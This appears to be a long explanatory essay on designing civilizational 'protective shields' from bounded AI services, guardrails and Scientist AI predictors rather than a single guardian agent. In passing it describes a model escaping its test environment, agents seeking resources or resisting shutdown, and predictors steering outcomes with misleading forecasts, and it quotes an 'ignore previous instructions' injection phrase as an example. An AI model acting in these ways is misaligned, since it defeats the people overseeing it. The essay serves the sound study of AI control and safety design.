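# Building protective shields from bounded AI services instead of agentic guardians

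## What a protective shield is and why some would build it without a guardian agent

A protective shield is a standing system that detects and counters threats to civilization as they arise. It is meant for threats that could cause global damage before ordinary institutions react, such as an engineered pathogen, a self-spreading computer attack, a swarm of armed drones, or an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, under the name "active shields". Of those who have taken it up since, some favour a guardian agent, a single AI that pursues the goal of protecting civilization and chooses its own means. Others would divide the work among many narrower AI systems, each with a limited job, and keep the overall direction in human hands.

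### Active shields

Drexler was writing about molecular nanotechnology, particularly assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A self-copying machine of the wrong kind could be tougher and more voracious than any living pest. Drexler argued that protection would be hard because a dangerous replicator would probably arrive before a system that could stop it. The replicator is far simpler to design, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system.

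He first considered the passive options. Researchers could confine replicators to sealed laboratories that destroy their contents when anyone opens them. Manufacturers could sell assemblers that make only certain products or copy themselves only a fixed number of times. The first developers could burn their records. He recommended all of this, but only to gain time, because somebody would eventually build an assembler independently. Preventing that permanently would take policing on a totalitarian scale, which he judged roughly as dangerous as the threat itself.

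Drexler called both hiding behind a wall and moving far away brittle methods of protection. A wall protects completely until it is breached, but a single breach is enough to let in a machine that can copy itself. An intelligent attacker can also study a fixed wall, and Drexler thought no wall would hold against "large-scale, organized malice".

He pictured active shields as nanomachines that behave somewhat like white blood cells and attack dangerous replicators of all sorts. Ordinary engineering has to cope with nature and clumsy users, but a shield has to cope with whatever an intelligent opponent could build, which makes it harder to design. To find out what would suffice, he proposed staging both sides of the arms race on a small scale. Engineers, hackers, hobbyists and automated design systems would repeatedly test threats against shields inside the sealed laboratories, and the promising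 shields would go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space.

Drexler could not describe the threats or the shields in any detail, so he argued from precedent that such a defence is possible. Cells hold off viruses and bodies hold off bacteria. Defenders fight on home ground, with stockpiles and local knowledge, and they can act while an attacker gathers strength. These precedents are weaker than they look. Drexler himself acknowledged that failures have been common too, and a species can survive an epidemic that kills a large part of it, but there is only one civilization to protect.

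The argument also has a political premise. If the outcome of an arms race is in doubt, the "leading force", meaning whoever first develops assemblers, is supposed to use its temporary military advantage to keep every rival from catching up. The shield then has to defend only against what attackers can collect in secret inside the territory it protects. Without that premise, it faces an open-ended arms race between equals, whose outcome Drexler admitted would be hard to predict. The original proposal therefore already relied on a good deal of concentrated power, even though the shield itself was supposed to threaten nobody.

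### The guardian alternative

If someone must hold that much power, one candidate is a machine. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a "powerful yet limited" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI competent across the whole range of human tasks. Its explicit goal would be to keep things on the planet under control while humanity works out how to bring about a good Singularity, the hypothesized point at which greatly superhuman AI transforms the world. In his journal paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he gave the Nanny mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and considered both permanent and temporary versions.

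Some of the design survives in wiki summaries. In the Alignment Forum's summary, the Nanny is connected to a global surveillance network and controls humanity's robots. The requirements listed in GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* include the system's ability to reinterpret its goals when humans prompt it, a duty to prevent any technological development that would hinder it, and a duty to yield control to another AI at a predetermined time. A system that blocks whatever would hinder it has to make an exception for the people who correct it and for the AI that replaces it, and the safety of the whole scheme depends on that exception.

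*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the more general concept of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else could thwart its plans, and it might be nearly invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could also be one. All of these could solve global coordination problems, for instance by ending a dangerous arms race that no single country can safely leave.

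A guardian agent has three main attractions. It is fast, because the same system detects an attack, chooses a response and carries it out, with no handover between agencies. It is unified, so one part of the defence does not undo the work of another. It can also adapt to threats that nobody foresaw, because a system with the goal of protection can devise new responses, while a collection of tools has only the responses its makers thought of. This adaptability is probably the hardest advantage to reproduce by other means.

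A guardian needs aligned goals and great power at the same time. If it is too weak to stop a determined state or a rival AI, it protects nobody. If it is strong enough for that, it may well be able to stop its makers from correcting it, so its goals have to be right from the start, and nobody can safely test them at full strength beforehand. According to GreaterWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a version of this objection, suggesting that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. If they are right, the proposal largely defeats itself, because the Nanny was meant to keep things stable while those problems remained unsolved. Goertzel accepted that building it would be risky but thought the alternative was worse.

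A bad singleton would also be harder to correct than a bad state. Bostrom observed that when a state turns bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, and its people may emigrate or see from more successful societies what they are missing. None of these remedies works under a singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance and security technology were good enough.

A guardian agent would be dangerous even if its goals were sound. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a Foresight Institute book chapter that updates the idea of active shields, argues that any central protector, including a world government, invites a struggle for control. The more power it offers, the harder people compete to capture it, and the less likely it is that all of them mean well. Rivals who fear a takeover may also strike before the protector is in place. The Foresight Institute would therefore build the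 shield as a "mutually suspicious" system of many components that watch one another as well as the outside world, so that if one goes rogue, the rest can combine against it. The institute has no simple answer to the risk that one side deploys its shield first, and it admits to the fear that a shield of any design "is itself a permanent military takeover".

### The parts of a shield and what they do

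To describe a shield made of many limited parts, we need names for the parts. A malicious program spreading through hospital networks can serve as an example.

An agent is a system that pursues a lasting goal by choosing actions for their predicted effects on the world. An AI would be an agent if it had the standing goal of keeping the world's hospitals online and was free to find its own ways of doing so.

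An AI service performs a defined task on request and then stops. Given a suspicious file, it might return a description of what the file does. A predictor outputs probabilities and takes no actions. It might give a 70 percent chance that the file will reach a second country within the hour. A guardrail blocks a proposed action when its predicted harm is too high. It might block an order to disconnect a network that ventilators depend on.

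A scaffold is ordinary code that calls AI models, passes results between them and triggers actions. For example, a script might send each new file to the analysis service and pass the answer to the predictor. The orchestrator selects which services run and sets their order and inputs. In the hospital case, it might request a containment plan first and then a software repair. An actuator, such as a network switch that cuts off an infected ward, carries out the protective action.

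Usage varies, especially for "agent". In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk on the future of AI, Drexler (2018) said the word has no sharp definition. He was inclined to apply it to any system best thought of as goal-directed that plans and interacts with the world. By that definition a self-driving car is an agent, but its goal ends when it reaches the destination. If an agent must have a persistent goal, the car doesn't qualify, and the word covers only systems with a standing reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, which are the systems that make people nervous about guardians.

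An orchestrator can be a scaffold, a human duty officer or an AI model. A scaffold that runs the same three services in the same order every time makes almost no decisions. An AI model that freely chooses each next step for as long as the emergency lasts begins to look a lot like the agent that the designers set out to avoid.

Any shield's response to a threat involves four functions. Detection is noticing that something is happening. Assessment is working out what it is and how much harm it could do. Authorization is approving a proposed protective action, and action is carrying it out.

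Drexler described a space-based shield against nuclear missiles that would sense that a thousand missiles had just taken off, assess this as an attempted first strike, and act by trying to destroy them. He did not name authorization as a separate step, and no general would command the shield from day to day. Its builders would authorize it years in advance, for one narrow class of event. Because it would fire only at massive flights of missiles, it would be useless for attack or for blockading space. Drexler also suggested making it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. This was what he meant by protecting without threatening.

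Advance permission suits a threat with an unmistakable signature, but most threats are harder to recognize, so it matters a great deal who or what gives permission. In 1983, the Foresight Institute recounts, the Soviet early-warning system falsely detected five incoming American missiles, and a single officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose to disregard the warning. The error could be caught at authorization only because detection was a separate function. A guardian agent puts all four functions inside one system, whereas a shield of bounded services can divide them among different components and people.

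### Two proposals and one question

In 1986, Drexler suggested that intelligence might come from many simple parts. He described an "Agora" system, a marketplace of independent programs that sell services to one another. Most would be simpleminded specialists, some proposing design changes and others analyzing them. He expected the system to be hard for any group to seize because many people would write the programs and many machines would run them.

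Most of the ideas for building a shield without a guardian come from two later proposals. The first is comprehensive AI services. In the technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described general AI as a growing range of task-focused services, including one that develops new services. He argued that security services of this kind could safely constrain AGI agents, even superintelligent ones, though he acknowledged that the claim was controversial.

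The second is Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. A guardrail could use its probability estimates to block dangerous actions proposed by other AI systems.

Both proposals describe the parts of a shield, but those parts must also be coordinated. Loose coordination may delay the response or leave gaps that a guardian would have covered, while tight coordination may turn the parts into the kind of agent they were meant to replace. Bostrom noted that a singleton need not be monolithic, since a shared code of conduct would be enough if it produced coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study. It remains an open question whether bounded parts can respond quickly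 and together without the coordination itself becoming an agent.

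## What makes an AI service bounded

A shield made of fixed tools could not adapt to new threats as a guardian agent could. Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) addresses this by making the development of new tools one of the services. "Comprehensive" means that the services together could eventually perform any task, including tool development. Drexler reasoned that AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can gradually automate AI research too, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

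### Services that build services

Suppose a hospital network needs a detector for a new strain of malware. Under this model, a group of development services would interpret the request, ask the hospital's staff to clarify it, suggest designs, and build and test a candidate. Later they would monitor the detector in use and upgrade it. The detector itself would only label files. That task doesn't require the ability to build AI systems, so the detector wouldn't have it.

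Drexler had several reasons for keeping development separate from use. Developers can use far more data, computing power and time to build a system than the system needs to do its job. They can pool the experience of many copies, as when a company improves its self-driving cars with data from millions of miles of driving a day. Perhaps most important, a stable product with a specific purpose is well suited to extensive testing before release. For a shield, the separation also has a drawback, because a detector that does not learn on the job stays out of date during a new kind of attack until its developers release another version.

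Drexler's main example of a bounded service is language translation. A translator takes in a text, produces a translation, and stops. Knowing a great deal of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering would make it better at this, and it could become superhuman at the task without ever having a reason to plan beyond the text it is translating. As Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) points out, Drexler's distinction concerns a system's goals, not its knowledge. Software becomes more agent-like as its goals cover more domains and longer periods. A service that analyses suspicious files can therefore have broad knowledge and remain bounded, just as a translator can.

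### Optimization as a constraint

Drexler argued that strong optimization can make an AI system safer, although AI safety researchers often treat it as a source of danger because a system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may find harmful ones. If developers optimize a system for one task and penalize it for the resources it uses, optimization will tend to remove abilities that don't help with the task, because they waste resources. He compared such systems to race cars, which can't carry a load of passengers, and buses, which will never set a speed record.

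Drexler gave no formula, but we can write the objective as

score = Q − λC − μE

where Q is the quality of the work, C is the computation used, E is the amount of unintended harm to people, and λ and μ are weights that the developers choose. If λ is zero, an idle skill costs nothing and may well stay. As λ rises, a skill survives only if it adds more to Q than it costs. Devious planning takes computation as well, so a heavily optimized system should have little capacity to spare for it. Drexler noted that λ need not match the market price of computing, since developers can set it higher in order to shape the system.

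This works only if the task has limits in space, time and scope. If the goal is to make as much money as possible, better optimization extends the system's reach. It also works only if the unwanted ability is useless for the task, and large language models have weakened that assumption. Drexler expected abilities far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", as the ability to steer vehicles would be from a translator. Today a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and operators switch it between jobs largely by changing its instructions. Training such a model is expensive, but the owner can spread the cost over all the jobs, so a general system is often more economical than the narrow ones that were expected to have the advantage. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this possibility in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), arguing that if many services need similar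 faculties, it would probably be more efficient to unify them in one system that can pick up new tasks quickly.

Drexler proposed a fallback in case development leads to opaque general systems that nobody trusts. Developers would have these systems produce a "learning kernel", a compact program that can learn many different tasks from supplied data. Rival systems would compete to make the kernel as short as possible without losing its ability to learn. Facts about geography, history or chemistry lengthen the program without helping it learn, so competition should remove them, along with any basis for a plan against people. The training data for each task would then restore only the knowledge that the task needs. Drexler offered this as an example of what is possible, and most developers have no commercial reason to do it.

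### Four kinds of bound

Developers and operators can limit a service's competence (what it is able to do), information (what it knows), authority (what it may do), and duration (how long it runs). A service may have one of these bounds without the others.

Developers bound a service's competence during training by choosing its tasks, setting the model's size and penalizing its use of computation. Drexler also suggested giving the system an efficient outside tool while it trains, so that pressure to save resources keeps it from developing its own version of what the tool does. A detector trained with a separate simulator of how programs spread would have to call the simulator whenever it needed that ability, and people could watch the calls. Bounding competence is attractive because it leaves an attacker nothing to unlock, but the bound is hard to verify because testers can show that a service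 has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one.

Developers bound a model's information by filtering its training data, for example by removing every paper on making viruses more transmissible. Drexler stated the general principle that information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be absent from its outputs. A component also can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it communicates with the others. Drexler acknowledged that a system can infer some of what is missing, but only within limits, because nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contains no language. A model trained on a lot of ordinary virology would have much less to infer to reconstruct the missing papers.

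The words "and use" in Drexler's principle matter as much as the filter, because a filtered model with web access can look the material up. The bound holds only if somebody also controls what the service reads while it works. Filtering also poses a problem for shields, because a service that assesses engineered pathogens may need the knowledge that a cautious developer would filter out. Drexler presented such measures as a catalogue of options and did not claim that any one would be enough.

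Permissions, passwords and budgets limit a service's authority from outside the model. A file-analysis service can't disconnect a hospital ward if the network switch rejects its commands. Most AI services today are general models that operators have narrowed with instructions and permissions. Permissions are much firmer, because an instruction to only analyse files is another input that the model will usually follow, while withholding a password restricts the model whether or not it cooperates. Neither instructions nor permissions make the model less capable, so a model that analyses an attack might write another if it had different instructions and a network login.

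A sufficiently competent model may also find a way around its permissions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, recounts that OpenAI's model o1 escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. One partial remedy is to monitor which other services a system uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organizes food production would naturally use services for preparing and delivering food, but an alarm should go off if it started using services for synthesizing neurotoxins.

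Duration is the easiest bound to describe. The service does its job, stops, and keeps nothing. Computers store memory in a distinct place, so operators can wipe it and start the next job with a fresh copy. Running only briefly removes most of the reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, because the benefits would come too late. Capping the goal doesn't have the same effect. An AI whose goal is to keep hospitals online 99 percent of the time, with no credit for more, may still seek every spare computer in the country to be surer of reaching 99 percent.

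A shield, however, operates continuously. Even if every service in it stops after an hour, something has to keep issuing new requests, and the services' time limit does not apply to whatever issues them.

### Drexler's security design

Drexler used the services model to argue that the world could live safely alongside superintelligent agents that do not share human values. His argument depends on powerful services arriving before dangerous agents do, and on civilization using the interval to prepare. An AI that is brilliant at hacking has a decisive advantage only if nobody else has comparable capabilities, and in a prepared world the defenders would have them.

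The preparation starts with design contests. Red teams of AI systems invent attacks, and blue teams invent ways to block them with a wide margin of safety. Drexler would run the contests with simulated physics that favours the attackers, but give the defenders as large an advantage in resources as they need. The teams would continue until they had explored designs for nearly every physically possible technology. This repeats his 1986 plan for a staged arms race, with AI systems playing both sides.

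Next, the defenders build the systems that worked in the contests and deploy them before any threat appears. They give these systems more hardware and computing power than the contests suggested was necessary.

Surveillance is then used to estimate reliably the most that each potentially untrustworthy actor could physically do. For instance, watching a laboratory's equipment and supplies might show the most it could produce in a month, whatever its owners intend. The shield will miss an attack if these estimates are too low and interfere with people who pose no danger if they are far too high, so Drexler asked for estimates that are reliable without being excessively conservative.

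The last part of the design is physical security measures that prevent whatever the untrusted actors could still do below those ceilings. Crude measures might require harsh interventions or tight limits on what people may own. Drexler presumed that well-designed measures could be milder and that designers could adapt them to what people in each situation would accept.

The red teams are hard to fit into a shield made of bounded services. A service that must invent the worst possible attack can't be limited in the competence that makes it dangerous, and its designs remain dangerous after it has stopped. Safety then depends on limits on authority and information, particularly on who may read the results, which Drexler did not specify.

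Drexler acknowledged that he left much else open, and he set aside the "thorny" questions of what people would want and how they would act. The design does not settle what laws the security services would enforce, how different legal systems would coexist under them, or how powerful states would be brought to accept the transition. It also assumes "unopposed preparation", which resembles the assumption in his 1986 book that a leading force would hold a temporary advantage. Drexler objected to global control by a well-aligned AGI partly because powerful actors would resist it pre-emptively, but a worldwide system for measuring and limiting everyone's physical capabilities could easily provoke the same resistance.

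His later answer, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), from his newsletter AI Prospects, is that rivals could negotiate to show one another enough to expose a coming attack while keeping other secrets. They might use automatic redaction, limits on the questions each side may ask, and permissions that need several parties' consent. These measures make the surveillance easier to accept, but the first two rivals still have to be persuaded to sign an agreement.

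### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if developers can build bounded services, their customers may not want them to stay bounded. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes this argument against the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best by some measure. The tool then shows that action to a person, who can use or ignore the suggestion, while the agent carries it out.

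Gwern's economic argument is that the person becomes the bottleneck. If people account for a share h of the time a decision takes, and AI does the remainder s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When h is one half, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. A trading firm with that limit would lose to one that had removed the person. As the AI improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the pressure to remove them grows. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

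His other argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. An agent can also do everything a tool does, by taking no outside action when none would help. So, given enough data to learn when not to act, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

Much of Gwern's evidence for this is compatible with bounded services, however. He counted it as a kind of agency when an image-recognition network chooses which part of a picture to examine more closely. That choice improves the answer without giving the network a lasting goal, and Drexler's model allows for task-focused agents that do far more. The economic argument is more of a problem for a shield. When an attack spreads in seconds, human approval looks like the bottleneck, and Gwern's formula applies to defence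 as well as to trading. Removing the person doesn't have to produce an agent, since a simple script can disconnect an infected computer without asking, but a script won't cope with an attack that its author did not foresee.

Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, and the weaker the services are, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are also hard to divide among services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split that work between one service that understands an idea and another that writes the essay. Assessing a new kind of attack may well be just as hard to split.

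A person or a system also has to combine the services. Ngo thought that an overseer service able to combine others for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to work over long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their disagreement is about how well such an arrangement would compete.

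In one of Ngo's scenarios, companies remove people for efficiency until a consolidated AI system runs the business with a goal like maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo also expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. The security design partly answers this concern, since defences already in place might contain agents that arrive later, but only if the services stay ahead long enough to build those defences.

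In his 2026 restatement, Drexler compared a safe AI system to the organizations that build spacecraft. Several AI models propose competing plans and criticize one another's, people choose among them with AI advice, and specialized systems carry out tasks with defined authority and resources. He contrasted this with the unitary agent that critics have in mind, whose plans are internal and may in effect be secret. He argued that finishing an assignment on time and within budget gives a system no reason to accumulate power. He considered deceptive AI and human misuse real risks, but saw them as problems of engineering and governance. A commenter on *How and Why to Read Drexler on AI*, a discussion of his recent work, complained that his slogan about intelligence being a resource does not connect with his claim that workflows can replace agents. The complaint seems fair. The spacecraft comparison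 shows that organizations can do very difficult things, usually over many years, but not that a divided system would be as fast or as cheap as an agent.

Drexler also claimed that practice had moved toward his view. He wrote that by 2026, systems with many components had become dominant, their orchestration had become central, and products sold as "agentic" mostly organized work on particular tasks. To support the point about components, he quoted a 2024 statement by Berkeley AI Research that such systems increasingly achieve the best results. But having many components doesn't tell us much about a system's goals, since a long-running agent that searches the web, writes code and tests it has many components too.

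Agents are common too. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. In *Import AI 441* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected agents to join people and scrapers on a crowded internet. Gwern was evidently right that customers would want AI to act as well as advise. But an agent that spends a day repairing software is closer to a slow service than to a guardian, provided that its assignment ends when it hands over the result and someone else decides on the next one.

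That proviso is easy to remove. Bayesian Investor relays the suggestion that intelligence is hard to build and agency is easy. If that is right, an operator could take the model that repaired the software, tell it to keep the hospitals running indefinitely, and give it the passwords it needs, without retraining it.

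## Using a non-agentic predictor to judge threats and responses

A shield needs to judge how much harm an attack could do and whether a proposed response would make things better or worse. Whatever makes these judgments has a lot of influence even if it never acts. A model with its own goals could steer the shield by giving harm estimates that are slightly too high or too low. Scientist AI is an attempt to design a predictor without such goals.

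Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They foresaw it helping scientists, double-checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping researchers build smarter AI more safely. Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. Its initial funding was $30 million according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

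The 2025 paper made its case without equations and described the system as safe by design. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They made the narrower claim that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through a pattern of misleading answers.

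### From claims to probabilities

Developers first train large language models to imitate human text, then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues suspect that both steps can give the models goals that nobody specified. Imitation may pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and rewards for approval favour answers that influence the reader.

The first stage of their pipeline therefore converts each source in the training data into statements that are either true or false, separating "someone claimed X" from "X". Suppose a criminal group announces online that it has infected a hospital's network. The dataset would record the announcement, with its date and place, but would not record the infection as a fact. Only direct measurements, the outputs of completed computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts. This also gives some protection against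 hidden instructions. If an attacker plants the words "ignore previous instructions" in a document, the system stores them as something somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion must achieve but have not supplied a finished algorithm for it.

The predictor then learns to explain the records. Whenever someone has asserted X, training must include the truth of X among the possible explanations. A helper model called the Explainer suggests others, and the predictor assigns each a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to rely mostly on facts in its explanations, because one fact can account for many records. For example, an infected network would explain the group's announcement, the staff's complaints and the odd traffic in the logs.

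The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that a statement should have after someone starts with a prior probability and takes all the evidence into account. Suppose that 1 percent of hospitals have this kind of infection. The group announces an attack in half the cases where the infection is real and in 2 percent of the cases where it isn't. After an announcement, the probability of infection is

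(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

The announcement makes an infection much more likely, but the announcement is still probably a bluff. The real predictor would have to make this kind of calculation for an enormous number of statements and causal theories, with a prior that favours simpler theories. Nobody can calculate that posterior exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it.

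The network can answer immediately, or take longer and average over several explanations from the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues warn that the immediate answers may be incoherent and may fail in unfamiliar situations. A new kind of attack is unfamiliar and leaves little time to respond, so a shield may have to rely on immediate answers when they are least reliable.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

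If developers reward a predictor when its forecasts come true, it can do well by making them come true. The second safeguard, consequence-invariant training, is meant to prevent this. Developers must not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers, or on what anyone expects to happen. They fix the dataset in advance and train the predictor only to match the posterior. If they later observe the effects of its answers, they can add those observations to the dataset for a future version, as ordinary records.

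The predictor can still forecast the consequences of actions, including the release of its own answers. The restriction applies to how developers train and choose the predictor, but they can ask it anything.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Consequence-invariant training treats cases alike if they differ only by a swap of futures that are equally probable given the past. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, partly in response to the predictor's published forecasts. A predictor that ignored this symmetry could drive the number to +5 by making a move to the right more likely whenever the number is below 5, and a move to the left more likely whenever it is above. Because left and right are mirror images here, a predictor that respects the symmetry must pull towards −5 just as strongly, so it can't drive the number to +5 from both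 sides. It could still drive the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

Real predictors make lopsided errors, so the symmetry requirement applies to the training process rather than to every predictor it produces. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is strong and that outsiders would struggle to check it by testing the finished system.

The rule would also forbid the operators of a shield from choosing a predictor by its results in use, which they would naturally want to do. Suppose a hospital group tries three versions and keeps the one that led to the fewest outages. This selects a predictor for its effects on the world, though it resembles ordinary quality control. To follow the rule, the group would have to choose between versions using tests on fixed data, even when it knows which version worked best in practice.

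### The guardrail rule

The predictor only answers questions, so a scaffold has to do everything else. In *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Before carrying out a consequential action, it uses the predictor as a guardrail to estimate the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty. *AI Safety* treats this check as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

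The designers first define a harmful event, such as the death of patients after a network failure. The guardrail then compares the probability of that event if the action goes ahead, p₁, with its probability if the system abstains, p₀. It makes the comparison in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

excess = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

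If the excess reaches a threshold that the designers have set, the guardrail blocks the action.

Suppose that on a quiet day a service proposes a software update that would raise the probability of harm from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. The log-odds rise from about −13.8 to −11.5, so the excess is 2.3. If the threshold is 1, the guardrail blocks the update.

Now suppose malware is spreading and a service proposes cutting off the infected wards. The probability of harm is 20 percent without the action and 5 percent with it. Acting lowers the log-odds of harm from −1.386 to −2.944, so the excess is about −1.6 and the guardrail allows the action.

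Log-odds measure relative change, so a threshold of 1 lets the odds of harm grow by a factor of up to about 2.7, whatever the starting risk. That permits an increase from 1 in a million to just under 3 in a million, or from 20 percent to about 40 percent. With a single fixed threshold, the guardrail would therefore block tiny added risks when the starting risk is low and allow very large ones during an attack. Designers could correct this with a second limit on the absolute increase in probability, or with different thresholds for different situations.

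A more basic difficulty is that abstaining is not a safe fallback for a shield. A chatbot's guardrail can usually withhold an answer without causing harm, but if a shield's guardrail withholds a response to malware, the malware keeps spreading. Bengio and colleagues say their framework assumes that withholding is the conservative option. They say that the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk, and that a system that takes actions needs a conservative default for when the guardrail refuses.

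The second calculation gave a sensible answer only because it counted the harm of doing nothing. To count that harm, the designers have to define the harmful event to include deaths from the attack. If they include only deaths that the shield's own actions cause, abstaining can never cause the event, p₀ is close to zero, and the guardrail will block almost every response.

Even with a good definition, the guardrail can only block responses. If the services propose three bad responses, it will block all three, and the attack will continue. The scaffold could instead use the predictor to score every available response, including inaction, and carry out the one with the lowest predicted harm. That would largely solve this problem, but a scaffold that keeps choosing actions begins to work as an agent, even if the predictor inside it does not. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around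 their predictor may be agentic.

### When plausible theories disagree

So far the guardrail has used a single probability for each outcome, but several theories may fit the evidence and give very different probabilities of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to limit the risk without knowing which theory is true.

They imagined a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. If the committee always uses its members' highest estimate of harm, its estimate can't be lower than the correct one. In practice, some theories are far less plausible than others, so the guardrail should ignore those and use the highest estimate from the rest.

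To decide which theories count, the guardrail ranks them by their posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction c of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

The guarantee requires c to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, so there is no guarantee if the prior gives the true theory zero probability. The result does not require the data to be independent samples from an unchanging source, which matters for a shield because attackers change their methods.

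Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple simulated game. On each turn, an agent chose one of ten options and learned from the resulting reward which options gave the highest rewards. If a reward was too high, an explosion ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games for each setting. At the start, the agent assigned equal probability to 1,024 possible rules for the rewards.

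When c was close to zero, the guardrail kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When c was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over all the theories. By the formula, a 95 percent guarantee in this game would require c below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, a range where the guardrail blocked nearly everything. The formal guarantee was therefore available only where the guardrail was of little use, even though the game was small enough for a computer to check every theory.

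The experiment also included a "cheating" guardrail that used the true theory to calculate each action's risk exactly. With a threshold of 10 percent per action, it too allowed many explosions, because the risks accumulated across actions. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10 percent risk give a total risk of 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

Caution is harder to define for a shield than for the agent in the game. The most alarming theory about cutting off a ward may be that ventilators will fail, and the most alarming theory about waiting may be that the malware will reach every hospital in the country. If the two worst cases come from different theories, comparing them doesn't show which choice is better. The designers would have to compare acting with waiting under each theory, then decide how much weight to give the theories that favour each choice.

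### The chance of a dangerous predictor

The 2024 result assumes that the guardrail's probabilities are honest attempts at the posterior. The 2026 paper addresses the possibility that training produces a predictor whose errors happen to serve a harmful end. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit over the whole period of use, compared with always abstaining. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far each one is from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. Their main theorem is

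probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band. If at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training raises that share no more than a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

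Those figures are invented. Bengio and colleagues report no measurement of either factor, and they say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The theorem is a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends on the arguments that both factors are small.

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the probability of all of them happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This caveat matters because if one shared flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the probability would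 be 1 in 100.

For C_bad, the argument is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that it rewards.

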